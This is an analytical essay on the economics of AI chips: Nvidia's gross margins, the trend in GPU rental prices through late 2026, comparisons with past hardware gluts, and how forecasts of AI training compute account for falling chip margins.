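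The study also contains some evidence of how Nvidia prices its chips when buyers have few alternatives. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules, scored only 0.32, so Chinese buyers paid about three times as much per unit of peak speed as H100 buyers did. The H20 kept plenty of memory, however, so it was a better product than its score implies. The H100's price fell only 13% between 2023 and 2025, from $30,000 to $26,000, even though the GB200 came to offer 1.8 times as much speed per dollar.

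Epoch AI found that performance per dollar, weighted by spending on each chip, rose by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36–66%). Most of the gain came after mid-2024, as Blackwell replaced Hopper. Nvidia's chips still made up 80% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, even though they offered less performance per dollar than competing chips.

### Nvidia's case for cost per token

Nvidia argues that this is the wrong measure. In a post from April 2026, Nvidia calls FLOP per dollar an "input metric" and urges companies to look at cost per token instead. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The calculation is

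cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a GPU / (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000.

The post applies it to DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, on two of Nvidia's products.

| | H200 | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per GPU-hour | $1.41 | $2.65 | 2 |
| Peak petaFLOP/s per dollar of hourly cost | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 90 | 6,000 | 65 |
| Cost per million tokens | $4.20 | $0.12 | 35 times lower |

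The GB300 appears to be twice as good a buy when measured by FLOP per dollar, but 35 times as good when measured by cost per token. The extra gain comes from faster links between GPUs, 4-bit arithmetic and better software. In a similar comparison, Nishball and colleagues found that the best GB300 system produced 17 to 32 times as many tokens per GPU as an H100, at a total cost about 70% higher, which makes each token 10 to 19 times cheaper.

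The principle is sound, because a cheap chip that sits idle for lack of data is a bad purchase. But Nvidia has an interest in the claim, since its chips do poorly on FLOP per dollar at current prices. Its table also compares one Nvidia product with another. To justify a higher price than Google's or Amazon's chips, Nvidia would have to show an advantage over those chips, and Nishball and colleagues report that the newer TPU v7 and Trainium3 have improved by similar amounts.

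Cost per token also describes running a finished model. For training, utilisation converts peak speed into useful work, so it can be used to calculate how much better Nvidia's utilisation would have to be to offset its higher price. A GB200 running at 40% of its peak does as much work per dollar of chip as a TPU v6e at 12% or a Trainium2 at 16%. Above those levels, the rival chips cost their owners less per unit of useful work, counting only the price of the chip. The full break-even points are somewhat higher, because a chip that does little work still takes up power, network ports and floor space. Even so, they are low enough that software probably doesn't explain the whole price difference.

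### Competition in 2026

In-house chips have not yet taken much business from Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own, and an analyst on the August call mentioned OpenAI's claim that its chip, Jalapeño, outperforms Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models, for one company or one cloud, whereas Nvidia's handle every stage of AI development and work anywhere. Amazon has its own chip, Trainium, but seems to see room for both. It agreed to install two million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, nearly twice the number of Trainium2 chips it shipped in 2025.

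About half of Nvidia's data centre revenue comes from customers other than the largest cloud companies, including neoclouds, governments and ordinary businesses. Most of these customers will never design an accelerator, so they would benefit from Google's or Amazon's chips only if they could rent or buy those chips at a good price.

Nvidia has less control over the market in China. In November 2025 Kress told investors that large orders had not come because of geopolitics and "the increasingly competitive market in China" (transcript reposted by Climateer Invest, 2025). Nvidia did ship some H200s there in mid-2026, under US licences, and said that the sales lowered its overall gross margin. Competition from Chinese accelerators may have forced it to accept a lower margin. But the H200 was two generations old by then, and the US and Chinese governments largely determined who could buy it,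 so other explanations are just as plausible.

Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which may be the most important change for prices. Epoch AI notes these sales but does not yet have them in its data. How far they could push down Nvidia's margin depends on what Google charges. To match a TPU v6e at Google's own procurement cost, Nvidia would have to sell a B200 for about $11,100, at a margin of 42%. To match Trainium2 at Amazon's cost, it would have to charge $14,900, at a margin of 57%.

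Google has no reason to sell at cost, though. If it charged enough to earn a 50% gross margin, Nvidia could match it by cutting its chip price from $35,000 to $22,200. That is a cut of more than a third, but it would still leave Nvidia a 71% margin on each chip.

For now, Google couldn't supply enough TPUs to force even that. Nishball and colleagues point out that the shortages holding back Nvidia also limit production of TPUs and Trainium, so customers who would prefer those chips often end up with Nvidia's. Nvidia, meanwhile, is raising its prices. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led the company to revise its pricing for the year to January 2028.

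## Can compute sell for less than it costs to make?

For a few years, compute can sell for less than it costs to make. Manufacturing cost sets a floor on the price of new accelerators in the long run, but not on the rent for existing ones, because their owners have already spent the money and can't recover it by switching the machines off.

### The lowest rent an owner would accept

Suppose a cloud company has an idle B200. At the 2 kilowatts and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour used earlier, running it costs 14 cents an hour in electricity. The company does better renting the chip out than leaving it idle at any rent above that, plus a little for staff and repairs. If many other companies also have idle chips, each gains by undercutting the rest until rents approach the running cost.

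Rent has to be much higher to cover the purchase of a new chip. Over four years of continuous rental, the owner of a B200 bought for $35,000 has to charge $1.00 an hour to recover its price, or 18 cents if the chip was bought at its $6,400 manufacturing cost. Based on Bernstein's Blackwell figures, the rest of the rack costs about $21,400 per GPU, and the building and power equipment cost another $29,700. Recovering the rack cost over four years and the building and power cost over 15 adds 84 cents an hour.

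| Rent per B200-hour needed to cover | Chip bought at $35,000 | Chip bought at $6,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| Electricity and the chip | $1.14 | $0.32 |
| Electricity, the chip, the rest of the rack and the building | $1.98 | $1.16 |

Interest, staff and idle time would raise all these figures somewhat. The $1.16 is the manufacturing-cost floor expressed as a rent for the whole system. If rents fell below it, compute would sell for less than it would cost anyone to supply with new hardware, even if Nvidia sold its chips at cost. At 40% utilisation, a $1.16 rent works out to 32 cents per quintillion FLOP, and a 14-cent rent to about 4 cents.

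The same reasoning applies to unsold new chips. Once Nvidia has paid for a finished accelerator, it is better off selling the chip at almost any price than keeping it. But Nvidia can stop ordering more, so prices below cost should last only until it has sold its stock and used up the parts it has already agreed to buy.

In the podcast interview quoted earlier, Patel described two ways to value an old chip. If cloud companies could buy as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 would have to match the new chips' cost per unit of work. Its rent would drop from about $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. If new chips are scarce, the rent depends on how much a customer can earn with an H100, and that amount rises as AI models improve.

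### What H100s have rented for

For most of 2026, rental prices followed the second pattern. No single public index covers the H100's whole history, and the available figures mix different kinds of price.

| Date | Rent per H100-hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Early shortage | about $8 | Reported peak |
| Early 2025 | about $12.30 | Listed by Amazon |
| Late 2025 | $1.49–2.99 | Listed by smaller clouds |
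| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of neocloud transactions |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate |
| October 2026 | $6.88 | Listed by Amazon |

*Understanding Nvidia's Upcoming Price Increase for H100 GPU Rentals* (Miller, 2026) is the source for the $8 peak and gives $1 to $2 for the low that followed. It is a weak source, because it describes Nvidia as setting rents that cloud companies set, and because Amazon's list price was well above $8 until mid-2025. Large customers probably never paid even $8. In early 2026, when one-year contracts cost a little over $2, some were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years before.

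The one-year contract prices are the best evidence, because most rental business is done under contracts of six months or more. They come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which surveys more than 100 cloud providers and customers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. Listed prices are a poorer guide because cloud companies tend to leave them unchanged for months, adjusting them only when almost none or all of their machines are rented.

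Rents fell through 2024 and most of 2025 because cloud companies had plenty of GPUs and demand was only starting to pick up. They cut prices to keep their machines busy before Blackwell arrived and made Hopper chips less attractive. Amazon lowered its H100 list price by about 44% in June 2025, according to the software company IntuitionLabs.

Most people in the industry expected the fall to continue, but demand strengthened in late 2025 as companies ran more open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then began using AI agents for long tasks. Memory prices jumped in January 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than their added memory costs, so some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new clusters. AI developers also renewed leases on old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

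So expensive new hardware pushed up the rent on old hardware, because competing chips arrived more slowly. By October, the transaction index reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) was about 60% above the contract low of a year earlier, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* also found list prices rising at several providers, although Amazon's was still $6.88, the price set by the 2025 cut.

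Even the low of $1.70 was above the $1.40 an hour that an H100 costs to own and run over five years, and about 14 times its electricity cost. The price decline in 2024 and 2025 therefore reduced the cloud companies' profits without bringing contract rents down to the floor. Rents for much older chips have held up less well. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median listed rent for the oldest group of GPUs fell 40% between October 2024 and November 2026, from $1.77 to $1.06, while that for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. These are rough trends because the chips and providers in each group change from month to month.

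### The cooling of late 2026

In November 2026 some rents began to fall. SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to other AI companies, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, adds that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at around $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. An index of rental deals from the data company Ornn showed that rents for the newer B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October.

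Musk replied that only deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him saying that tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive and that SpaceX's average rent was still rising. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the two claims are compatible, because customers renting small clusters had been paying far more than large customers for the same chips.

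A one-time event may also explain part of the fall. New US rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, leaving that capacity available to other customers. Сизов (2026) reports in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* that the head of one neocloud put it at perhaps one gigawatt, too little to cause a glut. In early December, three indices put the rent of a B200 at $6.62, $8.24 and $8.92 an hour. Even the lowest is more than three times the $1.98 an hour needed to repay a chip bought at full price.

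### Three gluts

Other markets for computing hardware have gone much further down, and their recoveries give some idea of what would happen to AI chips.

Nvidia has been through two slumps caused by cryptocurrency. People used its graphics cards to mine Ether, earning new coins by doing calculations for the Ethereum network. When the price of Ether collapsed in 2018, miners stopped buying and shops were left with unsold cards. Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45% lower than a year before. Its gross margin was still about 55%, so on average its products sold for more than twice their cost.

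The 2022 slump was worse. Nvidia had ordered large numbers of cards during the pandemic, when deliveries were slow, and they arrived just as demand from gamers faded. Ethereum then switched to a system that needs no mining. Stratechery's *Nvidia In the Valley* describes how this made whole mining operations worthless overnight and flooded the second-hand market with their GPUs.

In the quarter to July 2022, Nvidia took about $1.3 billion in charges, mostly for surplus stock, and its gross margin fell to 43.5%. Data centre products brought in $3.8 billion of its $6.7 billion revenue. If those products earned a 70% gross margin, everything else earned about 9%, so gaming cards sold for close to what they cost once the write-downs are counted. Nvidia cleared the surplus by cutting prices and delaying its next generation of cards. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the result two "fairly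 horrific" quarters. Demand for AI chips then rose sharply in 2023.

Memory makers have sold below cost. They expanded for the pandemic boom in computers and phones, and when it ended they had too much capacity and stock. Micron's revenue halved in the year to August 2023, to $15.5 billion, while its production costs, including $1.8 billion of write-downs, came to $17 billion, for a gross margin of −9%. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 on revenue of 32.8 trillion.

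A memory factory costs far more to build than to keep running, so its owner will keep producing even at prices that never repay the investment. The makers eventually had to cut output anyway. Micron started nearly 30% fewer wafers, and Samsung, which had held out longer, announced cuts in April 2023. Prices recovered as stocks ran down and AI companies began buying HBM, and SK hynix was profitable again by the last quarter of 2023. Micron's margin went from negative to 87% in three years.

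The glut in fibre-optic networks after 2000 lasted longest. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected. One of them, Global Crossing, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt and assets, including its network, that it valued at $22.4 billion. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued all the shares at about $400 million. An owner who has paid so little can make a profit at rents too low for the builder to survive, so bankruptcy can leave the surplus in place and keep prices low.

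Accelerators are more like memory than fibre in this respect. Cable stays useful for decades, and new equipment at each end can multiply what it carries. An accelerator becomes outdated within several years, so a surplus shrinks even if nobody switches a machine off.

### Could AI compute go the same way?

Supply is growing fast enough. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Shipments in 2027 would nearly equal those of the previous two years combined. New chips are also faster on average, so demand for compute would have to about double in a year to keep rents at their current level.

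Nvidia has also made it harder for itself to slow down. Its $390 billion of supply commitments, which help it beat rivals in a shortage, would oblige it to pay for parts it might not need in a slump. If it had to write off a tenth of them in one quarter like the one that ended in October 2026, its gross margin would drop from 75% to about 41%. That is slightly below its margin in the worst quarter of 2022, but Nvidia would still make a large gross profit. It has also promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing capacity from certain neoclouds if they cannot earn enough from other customers, and it would have to pay them when its own sales were weak.

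SK hynix's long-term contracts guarantee that the memory gets made, which would add to a glut. But their minimum prices would keep the cost of a new accelerator from falling as far as it otherwise might, so Nvidia would reach its own price floor sooner.

Demand is harder to judge. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose during the year while AI token prices fell sharply, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses used far more AI, but their spending growth slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company that rents B200s and sells tokens at those prices would need 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour to cover the same share of its rent. Better software and models can provide some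 of that increase, but if they don't improve fast enough, AI companies will have to rent fewer GPUs or pay lower rents.

There are already some signs of overcommitment. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who see AI start-ups with more servers than they need. Most large customers are tied to contracts of several years and have to keep paying whatever happens to the market. They can sublet spare chips at any rent that recovers part of the bill, so a surplus under long contracts can still lower short-term rents.

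Contract prices suggest that cloud companies expect rents to fall. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly revenue from a megawatt of capacity under contracts of different lengths. The last column below converts that revenue into rent per GPU, assuming 427 Blackwell GPUs per megawatt.

| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 million | $10.70 |
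| Three years | over $20 million | over $5.30 |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.60–5.00 |
| Build cost spread over five years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.30–3.00 |

If a five-year price were the average of the short-term rents the seller expected, most of these contracts would imply that rents fall by 40–60% a year. Sellers probably expect a slower fall. Some of the contracts date from when rents were lower, and sellers accept less for a long commitment because it helps them borrow. But even at 40% a year, a B200 that rents for $8.24 today would rent for $1.78 after three years and $1.07 after four, just below the $1.16 floor. Some of that fall would come from ordinary ageing, since newer chips would do the same work for less.

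Lenders may prevent a large glut by refusing to finance it. CoreWeave, one of the biggest neoclouds, pays about 7% on most of its debt because customers with top credit ratings back it. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of its ordinary bonds want 15–16%. If a new GPU's $56,400 share of the cost of a Blackwell rack is repaid over four years, borrowing at 15% instead of 7% adds 35 cents to the hourly rent the GPU must earn. SemiAnalysis warns that loans for new clusters depend so heavily on guarantees from the largest cloud companies that lending could stop once those companies can give no more.

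A shortage of data centres could also cause chip prices to fall while rents stay high. Some investors fear that chip makers will ship more accelerators than anyone can install. The supply of buildings and power would then limit the number of working chips, and unsold accelerators would pile up. Chip prices would fall towards manufacturing cost or below it, and the savings would go to whoever owned a site with electricity. Owners would also remove old chips to make room for new ones long before rents dropped to 14 cents.

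Some investors expect no glut at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs a hedge fund with large AI holdings, predicts GPU rents of hundreds of dollars an hour once AI systems speed up AI research. At $100 an hour, the rent would cover the cost of a B200 and its share of the rack in 24 days.

Rents seem likely to fall substantially from their December 2026 level, because they are several times what new hardware needs to earn and much more hardware is on its way. For rents to fall below the floor, something more would have to happen, such as demand barely growing for a year while the chips ordered for 2027 and 2028 kept arriving.

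### How a glut slows later supply

Below-cost rents would not last, because nobody would buy new chips to rent out at a loss. Suppose the world had twice as much compute as customers wanted at a price that covers the cost of new hardware. If demand grew 40% a year and nobody added chips, demand would catch up in about two years. If 15% of the chips were also retired each year, it would take less than a year and a half.

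Supply would then take time to recover. After the fibre glut, no new transatlantic cable entered service between 2003 and 2015. Micron cut its capital spending from $12 billion to about $7 billion in 2023, and SK hynix cut its own by more than half. A memory factory takes years to build, so these cuts probably contributed to the shortage that was raising the cost of accelerators by 2026. A glut of AI chips would lead TSMC and the memory makers to postpone factories too, and a few years later compute could be scarcer and more expensive than it would have been without the glut.

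Forecasters can therefore use the floor as a lower limit on the average price over a whole cycle, but the price in any one year can be well below it. An owner who needs to average $1.98 an hour over four years, but gets only 50 cents in two of them, has to average $3.46 in the other two. Investors who expect bad years won't invest until good years pay that much.

Cheap rents also apply only to chips that already exist. During a glut, a developer could train a model on idle accelerators for little more than the price of electricity. But if the next model needed ten times as many chips as were idle, somebody would have to manufacture the rest, and would want to be paid at least what they cost to make.

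## How do forecasts of training cost allow for falling chip margins?

Most forecasts of AI training start from an identity:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar.

The forecaster extends a trend for each term and multiplies the results. Chip margins enter through FLOP per dollar, usually without any mention, because forecasters measure it at the price buyers pay. For the chip alone, it has two parts:

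FLOP per dollar = FLOP per dollar of manufacturing cost × (1 − *m*),

where *m* is the seller's gross margin.

### Margins inside price trends

If engineers halve the manufacturing cost of a FLOP while the seller raises its margin from 60% to 80%, the price stays the same, because it goes from 2.5 times the old cost to five times a cost half as large. Anyone who looked only at prices would conclude that the technology had not improved. If the margin instead fell from 80% to 60%, the same halving of cost would come with a fourfold fall in price.

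Nvidia's recent chips are a mild version of the second case. On the Raymond James estimates, the manufacturing cost per petaFLOP/s of 16-bit speed fell by a factor of 1.29 from the H100 to the B200. An H100 cost $26,000 in 2025 and a B200 about $35,000, so the price per petaFLOP/s fell by a factor of 1.86, from $26,000 to $14,000. The remaining factor of 1.44 came from Nvidia charging 5.8 times its manufacturing cost for the B200, compared with 8.4 times for the H100.

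This split is rough. If the H100 sold for $20,700, the price implied by SemiAnalysis's figure of an 85% margin, the factor due to margin is only 1.14. Still, some of the 49% annual gain in price-performance between 2023 and 2025 probably came from lower margins.

Changes in sellers' margins distort price trends less over longer periods. If a seller's margin rises from 40% to 65%, its price goes from 1.7 to 2.9 times cost. That increase would hide technical progress of 31% a year over two years, but less than 4% a year over 15 years.

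### Cotra's levelling-off

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when a developer could afford to train AI powerful enough to transform the economy. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the report's model multiplies the two terms of the identity by a third, algorithmic progress, which accounts for better methods needing less compute for the same result. Each term grows exponentially at first and then levels off.

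In Cotra's model, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years at first and levels off after improving by six orders of magnitude by 2100, half as many as in the previous 60 years. Cotra acknowledged that this forecast was probably the least informed part of the model.

The curve has no separate term for margins. Cotra came closer to one in a separate breakdown of how compute could become about 144 times cheaper in 20 years. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 18, made up of three from more efficient transistors and six from designs suited to deep learning. Cheaper hardware accounts for the other factor of eight, from three economic changes that each halve the cost:

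| Economic change | What it alters |
|---|---|
| The chip industry spreads its research costs over more units | The margin that sellers need |
| Buyers spread the price of a chip over a longer life | FLOP performed per chip |
| Larger scale, more specialisation and further optimisation | Mostly manufacturing cost |

A chip designer recovers its research costs through its gross margin, so the first change is largely a fall in margin. Halving the price this way would reduce an 80% margin to 60%.

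The economic changes account for about two-fifths of the 144-fold improvement, measured in orders of magnitude. The first two happen because slower technical progress lets designs stay on sale and chips stay in use for longer. A forecaster therefore can't simply add them to a trend in which chips keep improving at full speed.

### Epoch AI's price trends

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) replaced Cotra's assumed curve with a trend fitted to 470 GPUs sold between 2006 and 2021. Their price-performance grew by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold in about eight years. Training compute for notable AI systems had grown much faster, so the dollar cost of training them rose about threefold a year.

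These were market prices, which included the sellers' margins. The data centre GPUs that developers had used for training gave about 2.5 times less performance per dollar than the trend for all GPUs. Epoch AI thought this was probably because Nvidia charged a large premium for them, though they also had faster links to other chips, which the measure did not include.

The report recommended that later researchers calculate a lower bound on the cost of training, the manufacturing-cost floor, by estimating Nvidia's margin and subtracting it from the price.

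### Pricing a chip that nobody sells

The next large study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), estimated what developers had spent on 41 leading models. The researchers had to deal with margins directly because Google had trained many of these models on its own TPUs, which had no sale price. They made a low and a high estimate for each TPU and took the geometric mean.

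| TPU v4 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | $2,203 |
| Price of an equivalent GPU | $12,119 |
| Geometric mean, used in the study | $5,176 |

The high estimate is 5.5 times the low one, which is also the ratio of a B200's selling price to its production cost. If the low estimate is right, the geometric mean of the two implies a gross margin of 57%, close to the 55% that Bernstein assumes for Google's partner Broadcom. The geometric mean may therefore be near what Google paid, although the researchers chose it as a midpoint between two uncertain bounds.

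The low estimate also depends on market prices. It starts from the cost of making an H100 system and adjusts for the TPU's speed and earlier release date. To adjust for the date, Cottier and colleagues used the trend in GPU price-performance, which matches the trend in manufacturing cost only if margins held steady.

They also had to separate the cost of the chip from that of its server, which they did using the ratio of server price to chip price, about 1.6. Chips usually carry a higher margin than the rest of a server, so this method assigns too much of the manufacturing cost to the chip. It gives $5,346 for an H100, while Raymond James estimated $3,100. Scaling down the estimate for the TPU v4 in the same proportion would lower its manufacturing cost to about $1,300 and the geometric mean to $3,900.

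Whether Google's Gemini Ultra cost more to train than OpenAI's GPT-4 depends on whether the price of Google's TPUs includes a market margin. Cottier and colleagues put the cost at $30 million for Gemini Ultra and $40 million for GPT-4. If energy was 9% of the total, the average in their study, Gemini Ultra would have cost $14 million with TPUs at manufacturing cost and $67 million with TPUs at the GPU-equivalent price.

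Excluding models trained on TPUs also raises the estimated growth in training costs, from 2.4-fold to about threefold a year. This is weaker evidence of the effect of margins, because leaving out half the models changes more about the sample than its chip prices.

Falling margins would also cause a problem for this kind of estimate, because the study counts the value that hardware loses during a run as a cost, at a rate of 28% a year. If Nvidia cut its margin from 80% to 60% within a year, the price of new chips would halve on top of the usual decline, and a used chip would lose 64% of its value. Training on chips a developer already owned would appear to cost more that year, even as new hardware got cheaper.

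Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. Chips made up 44% of the amortised cost of hardware and energy, so removing an 80% margin from them would have cut the total by 35%. Because costs were growing 2.4-fold a year, that cut would have delayed the billion-dollar run by only six months.

### How many years is a margin worth?

A cut in chip margins is equivalent to more years of growth when growth is slow. Vladimir Nesov considers slow growth in *Slowdown After 2028*. He compares the roughly 24,000 A100 GPUs that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the Blackwell site planned at Abilene for 2026. The newer system has about 160 times the computing speed, an increase of 3.55 times a year.

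Most of the growth in compute came from higher spending. Nesov estimates that the cost of the largest systems rose 2.35-fold a year between 2024 and 2026. The all-in price of a petaFLOP/s fell from about $45,000 to $22,000 over the same period, so price-performance improved about 1.4-fold a year.

If spending kept growing at that pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone would pay that much in 2030 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Growth had not slowed by 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's growth at fourfold a year.

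Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance. Nesov's projection has training systems becoming about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, repeating that takes

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050.

Two readers objected that Nesov's projection left out chip margins. One expected Nvidia's margin to mostly disappear by 2030, making data centres 30–60% cheaper. The other, who posts as romeo, suggested that margins should collapse when investment slows, so compute would grow faster than Nesov projected.

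Nesov replied that avoidable margins were at most about 60% of the all-in cost, which would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. His arithmetic is easy to reproduce. A 60% saving makes each dollar buy 2.5 times as much compute, and

ln 2.5 / ln 1.4 ≈ 2.7 years.

His more detailed estimate of 62% gives 2.9 years. The 2026 cost figures support a saving of about 30%, which gives only one year.

| All-in saving | Years saved at 3.55-fold growth | Years saved at 1.4-fold growth |
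|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Nesov added that an early fall in margins would make the later slowdown look worse. If $140 billion bought 2.5 times as much compute in 2028, training systems would have become about 5,000 times faster since 2022. Another 5,000-fold increase would take 25 years if speed grew 1.4-fold a year.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

romeo also proposed a way to forecast compute without using prices at all:

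training compute = speed per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips used in the run × training time.

For the three years after 2025, romeo expected speed per area to grow 1.35-fold a year, chip production 1.65-fold and the share used in the largest run 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's 3.55-fold.

The account probably belongs to Romeo Dean, because it discusses the scenario *AI 2027* as one of its writers would and gives the same growth rates as the scenario's *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). *Compute Forecast* takes the 1.35 from a historical trend and bases the 1.65 on the expansion of packaging and memory production. The last factor reflects the leading AI company's growing share of the world's chips.

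That share can't keep growing, because if it starts at 10% and rises 1.5-fold a year, it reaches 100% in less than six years. For the long run, romeo therefore dropped this growth and assumed that production grows 1.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold combined. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years instead of 22.6.

romeo first attributed the difference to margins, then doubted that a one-time fall could explain all of it. The doubt was justified. Growth of 1.56-fold instead of 1.4-fold a year adds up to a factor of 11 over 22 years. Removing an 80% margin makes a chip only five times cheaper, and even Nesov's extreme case makes a whole system only 2.5 times cheaper.

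The two forecasts had differed mostly over investment, and they converged once Nesov allowed spending to keep growing slowly. If investment rises 1.1-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, compute grows 1.54-fold a year, and both methods reach the second 2,000-fold increase around 2045.

The figures for 2026 allow a partial check of the chip-area method. Dean expected Rubin to reach 6 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic with 2.4 times the H100's chip area, but Nvidia lists it at 4 petaFLOP/s. If the area was as predicted, 16-bit speed per area grew 1.19-fold a year over Dean's three-year period, compared with the forecast 1.35-fold, while 8-bit speed per area, where Nvidia concentrated its improvements, grew about 1.5-fold a year.

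Production has been closer to the forecast. JPMorgan's estimates imply that chip shipments will grow 1.61-fold in 2026 and 1.43-fold in 2027, and chip area is probably growing faster because packages are getting larger.

The leading companies' share of the world's AI compute may be rising faster than Dean assumed. Epoch AI cites forecasts that imply roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, puts growth in the world's AI compute at about 2.2-fold a year. At those rates, the two companies' share would grow about 1.8-fold in 2026. The *Compute Forecast* projects that worldwide growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

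Chip area is a useful check on any forecast of falling margins. If Nvidia halves its prices and its customers spend as much as before, manufacturers must make twice as many chips, which is impossible during a shortage.

Nesov did not think the world's wafer supply would constrain a single training system with a limited budget. That is reasonable for one developer, which can buy a larger share of the chips, but developers cannot all increase their shares at once.

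### Building a price trend from its parts

In a later comment, romeo included prices again and reached Nesov's figure of 1.4-fold a year by a different method, assuming that nobody develops human-level AI before 2045.

| Component | romeo's assumption | Effect over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per unit of chip area | 1.25-fold a year | 87 times |
| Nvidia's margin | A one-time fourfold gain | 4 times |
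| Cheaper manufacturing | About 5% a year | 2.7 times |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.4-fold a year | about 920 times |

The product is right, but the components are not equally well supported.

romeo splits the past growth in speed per area into 1.25-fold a year from packing transistors more densely and 1.1-fold from better chip design. If density gains slow to 1.1–1.2-fold, as romeo expects, and design keeps improving at the same rate, the total is between 1.21 and 1.32. An assumption of 1.25 fits, and it lies between the 16-bit and 8-bit results for Rubin.

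Another participant in the discussion questioned whether density would keep improving if spending on AI chips stopped growing, since ever larger research budgets have driven the gains. Fast progress is also hard to combine with very low margins, because gross profit pays for the research.

The 5% a year from cheaper manufacturing looks optimistic. Nesov argued earlier that the cost per unit of area would probably not fall, because wafers are becoming more complicated to produce. Accelerators cost about $3,100 to make per H100-sized area of logic in the H100 generation and $3,000 in the B200 generation. The figure for Rubin is $4,100–5,100 if it has the area Dean predicted. Memory is the main reason for the increase, though it could become cheaper again.

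The fourfold gain from margins would cut the margin from 80% to 20% and the price of a B200 from $35,000 to $8,750. That price barely covers the $8,400–8,600 that Nvidia needs for manufacturing and development. Fourfold is therefore close to the most that the chip price could fall in the long run, but romeo uses it as a best guess.

A fall in margins also lowers only the price of the chip, as a reply to romeo pointed out. GPUs and their memory make up 42% of the cost of a Rubin data centre, so a fourfold fall in their price would make the whole system 1.46 times cheaper. Replacing romeo's factor of four with 1.46 reduces the total gain over 20 years from 920-fold to about 340-fold, and annual growth from 1.41-fold to 1.34-fold. Even these lower figures hold only if networks, buildings and electricity get cheaper per FLOP as quickly as chips do.

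Nesov worried more generally about adding "one-time" gains to a historical trend. Much of the long-term improvement in computing probably consists of such gains, and different people notice different ones. A forecaster who adds the ones they know about may count some twice, because the trend already includes them.

romeo's calculation mostly avoids this for margins, because speed per area contains no prices. The risk is greater for someone who adds a fall in margin to Epoch AI's trend of 1.39-fold a year. If margins were rising while Epoch's data accumulated, technical progress was faster than the trend and a later fall in margin would be an extra gain. If margins were falling, anyone extending the trend has already assumed that they will continue to fall.

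Dean's dollar figures include an assumption of falling margins. He estimates that in 2024 Google spent $22,000 on servers for each H100's worth of computing speed, while Microsoft, which bought almost entirely from Nvidia, spent $39,000. His forecasts for 2025 were $20,000 and $23,000, which would have shrunk Google's advantage from 44% to 13% in a year. The arrival of Blackwell explains some of this, but a gap this narrow also requires Nvidia's customers to pay much less margin per unit of speed. At the end of 2025, SemiAnalysis still put Google's all-in cost per unit of peak speed 38% below that of a GB200.

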